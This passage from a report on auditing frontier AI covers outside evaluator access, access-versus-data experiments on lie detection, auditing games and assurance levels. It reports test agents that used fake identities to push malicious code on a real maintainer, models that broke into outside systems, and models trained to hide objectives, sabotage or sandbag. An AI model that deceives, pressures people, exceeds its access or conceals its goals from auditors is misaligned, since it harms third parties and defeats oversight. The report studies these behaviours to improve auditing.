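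Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions while drafting the report and negotiating redactions. They stood by their main conclusions. Investigators with a legal right of entry would have less reason for this concern because they would not depend on invitations.

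### A British test of Mythos 5 and the product customers receive

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident the same month. It had given models a cybersecurity challenge with live internet access and their cyber safeguards switched off, and some of the agents acted against real people and organisations.

Willison (2026), a software developer who quotes the institute's technical paper on his blog, gives the dates as 25 to 28 July and reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts. According to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*, the actions came from 10 of the attempts, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19. The attempts involved several models, so 10 in 122 is not the rate for any one model.

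*AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the agents tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

The institute said that neither model was commercially available in the configuration it had tested, so the results may not reflect what customers would experience. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Mythos 5 goes only to invited organisations for defensive security work, and it ships without the safety classifiers (separate filters that check for dangerous requests or answers) built into Fable 5, Anthropic's generally available model. The test is therefore probably a better guide to what those organisations receive than to what Fable 5 customers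 receive.

Evaluators have good reason to switch safeguards off, because with them on, a harmless result could mean either that the model never attempted an attack or that a filter stopped it. Testing the model alone shows how it would behave if the filter failed. To predict what happens in a product, evaluators also need to test the safeguards. For example, if a model without safeguards attempts an attack in 80 of 1,000 runs and the safeguards stop 95 per cent of attempts, customers would see about four attacks in every 1,000 similar runs.

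Even this simple calculation needs care. Safeguards may work worse against unusual attacks than against those their designers tested, and most customers don't set their models hacking tasks. A test without safeguards isn't always the worst case either, because a customer might give an agent passwords, more time or access to important systems that the evaluator did not provide. The electricity supplier can learn very little from the British result about whether its chatbot will describe the payment rules correctly.

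However, some of the behaviour could carry over to other settings. Creating fake identities to pressure someone is a form of deception, and a filter built to catch hacking might miss it in a task unrelated to security.

In September Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covered four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests that an evaluation partner had built. The models had been wrongly told that they had no internet connection. Anthropic said that it was standard practice in such tests to leave out the safeguards that ship with its released models, and that it planned to assess the transcripts of the British incident separately.

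Evaluators can make these results easier to interpret by describing exactly what they tested. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic now recommends documenting test configurations so that others can reproduce the results. Useful details for a customer would include the model version, the active safeguards, and the agent's tools and internet access.

### Why developers limit access

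Developers mainly cite security and commercial secrecy as reasons for withholding information from outsiders. They argue that details of a model's weaknesses could help attackers, and they treat information such as computing power and training methods as commercial secrets. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish used both kinds of argument to defend the heavy redactions to a METR report on how fast Anthropic is developing AI. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he said the withheld details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

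Outside assessments carry security risks because attackers target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for using public models, and in May tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of its system that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes that the attackers got no sensitive information in either case. The cyber tests also show that an evaluator can cause an incident by running a model with its safeguards off.

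The commercial argument is harder to assess from outside because the same facts can be both trade secrets and evidence of risk. For example, information about how OpenAI trained its research model might have helped explain the attack on Hugging Face. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters story, reports that this overlap has caused disputes and that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

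### Embedded evaluators and secure access

Anthropic has since agreed to looser terms with METR. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team would have access much like an employee's. According to NDTV, the six team members have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

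The terms of these assessments differ mainly in what the assessors could see and who controlled publication:

| Assessment | What the assessors could see | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI incident, August | Selected messages and transcripts; interviews with researchers | Could redact any non-public information beyond the agreed scope and terms |
| Anthropic on misalignment, October | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
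| Anthropic on automated research, November | The internal report and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Most of what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | No veto over its findings; narrow redactions that METR can dispute |

Anthropic gives other outside evaluators less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers the company is developing. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest tier, though Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's access later. Researchers have begun to measure how much extra access improves an auditor's findings.

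Before the agreement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews matter because employees may be reluctant to criticise a safeguard in front of their managers. Casper and colleagues had earlier recommended combining technical, physical and legal safeguards so that auditors could examine a model closely without taking confidential information away. One such safeguard is to have auditors work on company premises with company hardware. Evaluators can also add their own precautions. METR (2026), for example, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, limits knowledge of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, and has them use codenames.

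Cotra wants outsiders to be able to check the evidence themselves, but none of these arrangements allows that. She argues that the field cannot develop safety standards if everyone has to rely on judgements they cannot inspect. Full publication would raise the security problems that developers describe, but companies could publish more low-risk evidence, such as how often their monitoring missed planted test cases.

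Sharing evidence can also help a company find its own mistakes. After its first scan of about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic knew of three unauthorised intrusions by its models. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, it discovered a set that the scan had missed, and that set contained a fourth intrusion.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to be much of a check on Anthropic, which gives it access. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably exclude METR from assessing Anthropic.

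METR's published reviews are some evidence against the charge that it cannot be critical, since it called one of Anthropic's arguments far from adequate and thought the company might have crossed its own warning threshold. Gyges' point about authority is harder to answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. But Anthropic could withdraw METR's access, and METR, unlike a bank's regulator, would have no legal power to get it back.

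## An experiment on how much access auditors need

The outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI had very different levels of access, but nobody could repeat an assessment with more access to see whether its conclusion would change. Researchers can do this when they build the audited models themselves or use open ones. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) audited more than 3,000 small models and four large language models. They varied the auditor's access to each model's internals, the number of queries the auditor could make and the computing power it used.

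### The argument over black-box audits

The study tests an argument that two 2024 papers made in different ways. Casper and colleagues argued that auditors cannot audit a model rigorously if they see only its inputs and outputs. As far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading private models had until then consisted mostly of tests with only this access. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

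With white-box access, an auditor can also calculate which change to an input would push the model towards failure, instead of guessing. The auditor can then train the model on a few new examples to check whether a harmful ability that the developer suppressed comes back.

Casper and colleagues also give an example in which an auditor suspects that a chatbot adapts its answers to the user's politics. An auditor who sees only outputs can only collect conversations and look for differences. Access to the model's internal activity lets the auditor test whether that activity contains information about the user's politics. If it doesn't, the chatbot is much less likely to be adapting its answers this way, though a weak test could miss the signal.

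Cen and Alur think the amount of access auditors get beyond the black-box minimum should depend on the purpose of the audit. They treat an audit as a statistical test. The auditor starts from a presumption, for example that a hiring tool treats men and women alike, and decides how much risk of a wrong accusation or a wrong clearance is acceptable. The auditor can then calculate how much evidence is needed. The choice of presumption matters because whoever wants to overturn it bears the burden of proof.

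Neither paper measured how much an auditor gains from each extra kind of access. Cen and two other researchers have now tried to do so.

### How the experiment worked

In the experiment, a probe stands in for the auditor. A probe is a small neural network that takes whatever the auditor can obtain from the audited model and returns an answer, such as the chance that a reply is a lie. It learns from examples for which the researchers already know the right answer. Goyal and colleagues followed the same steps for each task:

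1. **Choose the task.** The researchers picked something to detect or estimate, and a measure of how well the probe did.
2. **Set the levels of each resource.** Access started with the model's answer alone, then added numbers showing its confidence, then its internal layers. A neural network processes an input through a series of layers, and the researchers revealed them in order, beginning with the layer nearest the output. Data meant the number of queries or transcripts. Computing power meant the size of the probe.
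3. **Train a probe for every combination.** Each probe could use only the resources in its combination.
4. **Test it on new examples.** The researchers ran each combination 64 times to allow for chance.
5. **Connect the combinations that did equally well.** If a few queries with one internal layer work as well as many queries without it, an auditor can use data in place of access.

The researchers score estimates by their average error over all the test models. If a model's true fairness gap is 0.20 and the probe estimates 0.15, the error is 0.05. They score detection by AUROC, the same statistic as the AUC in the sepsis studies. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

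### Estimating a fairness gap

The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, models that here output "yes" or "no" for each person. Each classifier took five numbers as input, one of which indicated which of two groups the person belonged to. The fairness gap was the difference between the two groups' rates of "yes" outputs, whereas New York's impact ratio divides one such rate by another.

The probe received the classifier's answers to between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, except with the smaller probes. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

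This is expected, because the classifier's answers define the gap. If half of each group gets a "yes", an auditor who counts the answers for 50 people in each group will typically misjudge the gap by about 0.08. With 1,000 people in each group, the typical error is about 0.02. Looking inside the classifier does little to reduce this sampling error.

### Detecting substituted answers

In the second task, a dishonest developer receives the auditor's query but returns the model's response to a different query. City staff ran the Amsterdam journalists' tests, so the journalists had to trust them not to do something similar.

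Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 classifiers for this task. For each query, they chose a substitute as similar as possible to the real query, but which the classifier put in the opposite class with about the same confidence. The probe then had to distinguish real responses from substituted ones.

With only the "yes" or "no", the probe's AUROC was about 0.50, regardless of its size or how many queries it had. A "yes" looks the same whichever query produced it. Adding the classifier's confidence raised AUROC by 0.08, the layer nearest the output added 0.06, the layer nearest the input added 0.05, and the middle layer added almost nothing. These gains are averages over all amounts of data and computing power, and together they bring AUROC to only about 0.7. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier.

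These results depend on how carefully the developer cheats. When the researchers chose substitutes without matching the classifier's confidence, its confidence in the substituted answers was usually close to zero, so an auditor who could also see the confidence score could detect the substitution almost perfectly. The experiment also assumes that the developer hands over the real internal activity for the substituted query. The researchers argue, plausibly, that activity across many layers would be harder to fake than a single answer, but they did not test this.

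The result also qualifies Cen and Alur's point that black-box evidence certainly reflects the system's own behaviour, which is true only if the auditor's queries reach the system. An auditor could check this by sending some of the same queries through an ordinary customer account that the developer cannot recognise as the auditor's.

### Detecting lies by language models

The third task used four open-weight language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from an existing dataset in which a user asks whether a simple statement is true, for example that Bishkek is the name of a city. The model had hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe received the user's question and the reply, but not the instructions.

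Averaged over the four models, a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers reached an AUROC of 0.90. With 100 transcripts and one internal layer it reached 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and one layer it reached 0.98. Further layers added 0.01 or less each. To reach 0.90, the probe without internal layers needed a summary of the probabilities the model gave to the words in its reply, which many chatbot users never see. With the text alone, it reached 0.86.

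The averages hide large differences between the models:

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, text only | 3,000 transcripts, text and word probabilities | 100 transcripts, plus one layer | 3,000 transcripts, plus one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Gemma | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Llama | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Qwen | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

For Mistral, 30 times as many transcripts more than made up for the missing layer. For Gemma they roughly made up for it, and for Qwen they fell far short. An auditor therefore cannot work out how many transcripts make up for the layer on one model and assume that the same number holds for another.

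The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With full access and all the data, AUROC fell from about 0.99 to an average of 0.67. In one new setting, a user stated a harmful purpose and asked whether the model knew the answer to a dangerous question, and the model falsely denied knowing. In another, the model deliberately chose the wrong option in a multiple-choice question. Here, the probes with full access did no better than chance on Llama (0.49) and Mistral (0.47). Probes without access to internal layers did slightly better, at 0.57 and 0.56.

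More transcripts also tended to make the probes with internal layers slightly worse on new kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie. A model that deceives people for its own reasons would have no such instruction. For an auditor looking for such a model, 0.67 is a better guide than 0.99 to how useful the method would be, and even 0.67 may be too high.

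### How far the comparison holds

The three tasks suggest that an auditor can measure a disparity from outputs but may need internal access to detect dishonesty by a developer or a model. The reasoning for this is stronger than the experimental evidence. A fairness gap is a difference in outputs, and a substituted "yes" cannot be detected from the answer. Lies are an intermediate case, because the text alone revealed a good deal about whether the model was lying.

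The experiment made auditing for fairness easier than it usually is, because the queries came from the same population that the researchers used to calculate the true gap. An auditor who writes test CVs cannot be sure that they resemble those of real applicants. Suppose a tool shortlists every applicant with a degree and no one else, and half of the men and half of the women in the test CVs have one. The measured gap is zero. If 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women who actually apply have degrees, the real gap is 0.20. Testing more CVs of the same kind would make the auditor more confident in the measured gap without bringing it closer to the real one.

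The classifiers were also far simpler than a hiring tool that reads CVs, and the researchers had 1,155 of them with known gaps for training the probe, a collection that an auditor of a single commercial product doesn't have. An auditor with enough real outcomes can measure a gap without a probe by counting them, as New York's auditors do. But the count doesn't show what caused the gap, and Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests while its reasoning remains biased.

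The experiment also leaves out most of what Casper and colleagues wanted from white-box access. It used probes that only read internal activity, and did not include searching for inputs that make a model fail, training the model further or examining its training data. The study therefore supports the view that outputs are sometimes not enough, but provides little evidence of how much a skilled team with full access could find.

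The finding that computing power mattered little for detecting lies and substituted answers is similarly narrow, because it concerned the size of the probe, which went up to 100,000 parameters for substituted answers and 30,000 for lies. A simple statistical model with no hidden layers detected lies about as well as the best probes. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, needed a great deal of computing power just to read the transcripts.

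### Auditing games

Other experiments have tested auditors who could investigate freely. In an auditing game, one group gives a model a secret fault and another tries to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model they had trained to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers.

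*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues recount that the team that could only query the model did not. This is consistent with the case for deeper access, but it is only one team's failure on one model. The other teams may have been more skilled. The failed team also lacked both the weights and the training data, so the result cannot show which it needed.

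Human teams cannot replay a game once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports a rerun in July 2025 with an AI agent as the auditor. The agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and the rate rose to 42 per cent when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. Access stayed the same, so the gain came from using more computing power. Tools for reading the model's internal activity and for searching its training data were both key to success. The agent might do worse on other models, because the researchers developed it on the same game.

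Sheshadri and colleagues then built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They gave an AI investigator ten guesses at each model's secret and compared its tools:

- With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs.
- With black-box tools that used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, it succeeded in 52 to 58 per cent.
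- No tool that used the model's internal activity did as well as these, and one reduced success to 22 per cent.

This seems to contradict the lie detection results, in which one internal layer helped a great deal, but the tasks differed. Goyal and colleagues trained the probe on labelled examples of what it had to detect, whereas the investigator had to work out what was wrong. It often had the evidence but missed its meaning. In one case, the model's hidden behaviour was faking solutions to pass tests. An internal tool pointed to the format of programming problems, but the investigator asked general coding questions and never checked for faked solutions. A better investigator might get more from the same tools.

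"Black-box" access in this experiment also allowed more than an ordinary customer can do. The best black-box tools let the auditor write the start of the model's reply, or have the model continue a text outside the usual chat format. An auditor limited to a company's chat window would have had only the methods that succeeded about a third of the time.

The results also depended on how a model had acquired its behaviour. The investigator did best on models trained on documents describing the behaviour. On models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which kind a real model with a hidden fault would resemble more. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes another game, from the UK AI Security Institute, in which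 auditors misjudged most of the models even with internal access.

Reading transcripts can be enough to identify a sabotaging model that doesn't hide its behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a game at Anthropic with three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human auditor used them to identify all five models correctly within two hours. In its own reports, the agent singled out only one of the three saboteurs, because averaging over thousands of transcripts obscured the clearest examples. The auditor was an Anthropic researcher who audits models before the company releases them, so an outsider might have needed longer. The saboteurs were not trained to conceal their behaviour, and the researchers do not extend their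 conclusion to models that hide it.

### Who holds each resource

Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could negotiate over access, data and computing power together. A company that refuses to reveal internal layers might offer more queries instead, and a regulator could specify the combination that each kind of audit needs. This seems sensible for a fairness audit, but it is a poor trade for an audit of the developer's honesty, because in the substitution task no number of "yes" or "no" answers made up for the missing access.

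The developer often controls the data too. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that limits on how fast evaluators can send queries may leave them with too few results for statistical significance. An agreement to provide more queries should therefore specify how many evaluators can send and how fast, as well as whether the product's safeguards are switched on.

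A deployer's position is almost the reverse of an outside evaluator's. It holds the application's records but cannot see inside the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) calls this grey-box access, using the term differently from Casper and colleagues. The electricity supplier knows which customers use the chatbot and can use its records to check whether the chatbot offers instalments less often to older customers. It cannot tell from those records whether the test results the developer advertised came from the model it is now using.

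## Two proposals for organising audits: three layers and four assurance levels

Some faults appear only in a finished product, so testing the model alone can miss them. Testing the product may expose a fault without showing its cause. Two proposals for organising audits address this problem. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) sets out three kinds of audit, covering the developer, the model and each application. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) focuses on the companies with the most capable models and grades audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve.

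### Developer, model and application

The first layer is a governance audit of the company that trains the model. Auditors review how the company manages quality and risk, compile a record of how it developed the model, and establish who is responsible for which decisions. They have more access than the auditors in the other layers, including access to staff, facilities, internal documents and training data. The company's managers receive the full report, and regulators and application builders can receive parts of it.

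In the second layer, auditors test the model after its initial training but before its release. Nobody can list all its future uses at that point, so Mökander and colleagues recommend measuring qualities likely to carry over into many products. Their examples are performance across many tasks, robustness to unusual or hostile inputs, resistance to attempts to extract personal data from the training text, and truthfulness. One truthfulness benchmark has 817 questions on 38 subjects, including health care and politics, but a good score on it would not show that the model gives accurate answers about electricity tariffs.

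The third layer is an audit of each application. Auditors check that its purpose is lawful and falls within the uses the developer allows. They then study its effects on different groups of people, before launch and while it is in use. Mökander and colleagues think black-box access and public information are usually enough for this. They would make the first two layers compulsory for every developer of large language models but use application audits more selectively.

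Each layer supplies evidence for the others. For example, if a model audit found that a model tends to invent a rule when its source documents don't contain one, the auditor of the electricity supplier's chatbot would ask the chatbot about payment terms that the supplier's documents don't mention. If customers still received invented rules, records of those answers would go to the developer, which should use them to improve the model and its documentation. The next governance audit would check whether the developer has a way of doing this.

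This exchange requires more cooperation than auditors can now expect. An application auditor who relies on public information would learn no more about the model than the builder of a hiring tool does. Black-box access may not be enough either, as testers in Singapore found. Model developers, in turn, may have little commercial reason to collect records from their customers' products.

### Limits of the three layers

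Mökander and colleagues acknowledge that auditors lack reliable ways to measure qualities such as truthfulness and robustness, and that a benchmark becomes less useful once developers aim for a high score.

Mökander and colleagues also leave open who should conduct the audits. Their options include private firms, a government agency, an industry body, nonprofits and an international organisation. Private firms would have reason to innovate, but they need the goodwill of the developers that hire them. A government agency could be more consistent and independent, but slower. Mökander and colleagues want auditors to be independent and also to work closely with developers, and they accept that people may reasonably doubt the independence of such auditors.

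Their plan excludes governance audits of application builders because there are too many builders. An auditor could therefore test the bank's hiring tool without examining how the bank makes decisions about it. In Amsterdam, such an audit would have missed the city's decision to overrule its Participation Council.

Governance audits also depend on there being few developers to audit. If training a large model became cheap, auditors could not keep up. Audits cannot address some harms, such as translators losing work to a model that performs exactly as its developer intended.

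### Auditing the whole company

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. It was founded on the idea that AI companies should not evaluate their own work, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank that aims to make frontier audits effective and universal. It plans some pilot audits but does not intend to become a regular auditor.

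Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as one in which outsiders verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep and secure access to unpublished company information. The proposal covers developers whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the most capable ones. It focuses on models with private weights, because open-weight models raise different problems of access and control.

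The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- **Misuse:** for example, cyberattacks, fraud or help with weapons.
- **Unintended behaviour:** systems acting in ways that nobody intended and that could cause large-scale harm.
- **Information security:** theft or sabotage of model weights, research or customer data.
- **Social effects:** harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence.

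Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue. The list covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier AI or did not cause very significant harm. The second exception is large, because most customers who get a wrong answer about their bills suffer a small loss.

They want auditors to examine the company as a whole because an accurate finding about one product can give a false impression of the company. The most visible product may be safe while a more dangerous research model runs inside the company. In the later attack on Hugging Face, for example, most of the agents ran on an unreleased model. A company may also protect its public service well but store its weights carelessly. Changing a filter or adding a tool can make earlier test results obsolete. Safe components can also form an unsafe system,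 as in Neumann and Singh's workplace chatbot.

Auditors would look at the company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance together. Records of computing power can reveal a large training run that the company has not disclosed.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) shows how much confidence an auditor has in a conclusion, not how safe the audited company or system is. For example, an AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

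| Level | Duration | Typical access | Confidence in the conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, with filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | The auditor found no glaring problems in what it examined | Concealment; abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems |
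| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access; safety documents; samples of training and testing logs; wider interviews; some continuous monitoring | The conclusion rests mainly on direct evidence | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | The conclusion is highly likely to be true | Tampered monitoring; collusion between several parties |
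| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections as well | The conclusion should hold even if the company tries hard to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has anticipated |

The lower and higher levels differ mainly in how far the auditor trusts the company. At AAL-1 the auditor largely accepts the company's statements. At AAL-2 the auditor checks evidence directly but still assumes the company is not actively deceiving it. Only the two highest levels address deliberate deception.

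In an interview with Lawfare, Brundage discussed this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines cut their emissions when the software detected a test. At AAL-2, auditors would try to confirm that they are testing the model that customers use. Goyal and colleagues' experiment with substituted answers suggests that auditors would need more than the model's answers to confirm this.

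Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced, which might mean companies that had a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year.

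The independence rules also become stricter at higher levels. At AAL-1, an auditor has to do little more than disclose conflicts of interest. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must fund the audit, and an oversight body can inspect the auditors' work.

Auditors would also update some conclusions more often than others. They might review governance once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they happen, and monitor the behaviour of live products automatically.

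### Trials in 2026

Brundage and colleagues thought companies could undergo AAL-1 audits immediately and AAL-2 audits by early to mid-2026. They were unsure about the higher levels but suggested early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4 if companies and funders invested heavily.

They count an earlier METR review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment arguably falls short of AAL-1, because the reviewers worked only from the internal report, and an AAL-1 auditor would normally also test the model.

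A newer trial comes closer to AAL-2. According to Zvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, specialises in detecting models that scheme against their developers, and will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will have access to unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and OpenAI's researchers. They will assess four claims:

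- Training did not reward models for subverting human control.
- Strong tests do not provoke such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

The trial resembles AAL-2 in length and access, but it is far narrower than an audit of a company's overall risk. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but it cannot redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Zvi, a blogger who writes about AI, welcomes the trial but argues that it falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

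METR's team at Anthropic has broader access, but the remaining restrictions mean that it does not meet the description of AAL-3 either.

Auditors also lack detailed standards for these engagements. AVERI staff helped write the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which Brundage calls a "bronze standard". He wants a "gold standard" that specifies, for example, when companies should disclose their training processes to auditors and whether auditors should receive company laptops.

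### The case for starting with the developer

Brundage and colleagues choose to audit "upstream", near the start of the chain from model to user. There are few frontier developers but many application builders, so a small number of skilled auditors can examine the models behind a large share of products. An improvement to a model can also benefit every product that uses it.

Mökander and colleagues give a precedent from facial analysis. Researchers found that commercial software was worse at classifying the gender of darker-skinned women than that of lighter-skinned men, and the companies quickly improved their products once the results were public. That software did one job, so the fault was easier to measure than most faults in a general-purpose model. An update to such a model can introduce a fault into every product built on it at once, so one audit of the model does not remove the need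 for later tests.

Some dangers exist before anyone builds a product. A thief could steal a model's weights, or a model could cause harm during the developer's own tests, as happened at Hugging Face. A hospital or electricity supplier could not have checked for these dangers.

The proposal does not cover companies that only build on or use another company's model. Brundage and colleagues leave the question of how a system behaves in particular high-risk settings to deployment-level assessments and sector-specific rules. A developer could therefore do well in an AAL-4 audit while the electricity supplier's chatbot still quoted an out-of-date tariff.

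### The case for starting with the context

In *AI safety is not a model property* (Normal Tech, March 2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can rarely judge safety from a model alone. They give the example of a phishing email, whose text may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harm is in the web page it links to, which is not in the model's input, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails.

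They conclude that most defences against misuse, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites, belong outside the model. They also think a company can detect misuse more easily by reviewing an account's many requests than by judging each request as it arrives.

The essay is mainly about misuse. It says that its argument applies less strongly to problems such as bias, and it makes exceptions for material that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children. In reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, so a blanket rule in either direction is unhelpful.

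Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger against relying on a model's refusals than against testing models. They want outsiders to test what attackers could do with the newest models, so that society has early warning. They prefer outsiders because a developer might not want to find a danger it cannot fix. This reasoning is close to Brundage and colleagues' case for independent audits, although Narayanan and Kapoor would use the results mainly to build defences elsewhere.

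### A biased CV ranking and help with a biological weapon

Suppose a language model scores women's CVs, on average, a fifth of a standard deviation lower than those of equally qualified men, and each group's scores follow a bell curve. A model audit might find this gap, and the developer could then reduce it for every customer.

The effect on applicants depends on the employer's cutoff. If one employer's cutoff admits half of the men, it will admit about 42 per cent of the women, an impact ratio of 0.84. If another employer's cutoff admits 2 per cent of the men, it will admit about 1.2 per cent of the women, a ratio of 0.6. The same model would pass the four-fifths rule at the first employer and fail it at the second.

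A model auditor cannot know those cutoffs or who will apply. Mökander and colleagues add that what counts as unfair discrimination varies between countries and settings, so they would judge discrimination mainly at the application level. An audit of the finished tool is therefore essential for catching biased hiring, and a model audit mostly helps to find and fix the cause.

Help with a biological weapon is different. An attacker can choose whichever product has the weakest safeguards, so auditing one hospital's or airport's chatbot offers little protection. Auditors have no group of applicants whose outcomes they could compare, and waiting for evidence from real use could be disastrous. They therefore need to test the model before release, both with and without its safeguards, and to check the security of its weights.

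Context still affects how auditors should interpret the results. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a would-be attacker needs materials, equipment and laboratory skills as well as information. They criticise an OpenAI study that compared people using a language model with people using only the internet, because it measured access to information and not the harder parts of an attack. Their claim that getting information is not the hardest part dates from early 2024, so auditors need to check it against each new generation of models.

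*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, similarly recommends that reviewers ask whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbes. A useful model audit therefore has to include a realistic account of the attacker, even though no deployer is involved.

### The industry's position

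The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessments can complement a company's own safety work but cannot replace it, because internal teams know their systems best. It says outside assessors can confirm the developer's results (for example, by repeating a test), apply their own methods, or supply expertise the company lacks.

The forum acknowledges that repeating a test exactly is difficult, because models give varying answers and the original test may depend on confidential software. It also notes that a reviewer who reads only the documents learns how safeguards are supposed to work but not whether they work.

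Brundage and colleagues agree with the forum that audits do not replace internal work, but the two sides differ more over who controls the audit. In the forum's account, developers choose when and how deeply to involve assessors, and give them only the information they need. At AAL-3, the auditor decides what to examine. The forum's members would be the companies under audit, so they have an obvious interest in narrower audits, though limiting access also reduces the risk of leaks.

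### Criticisms and replies

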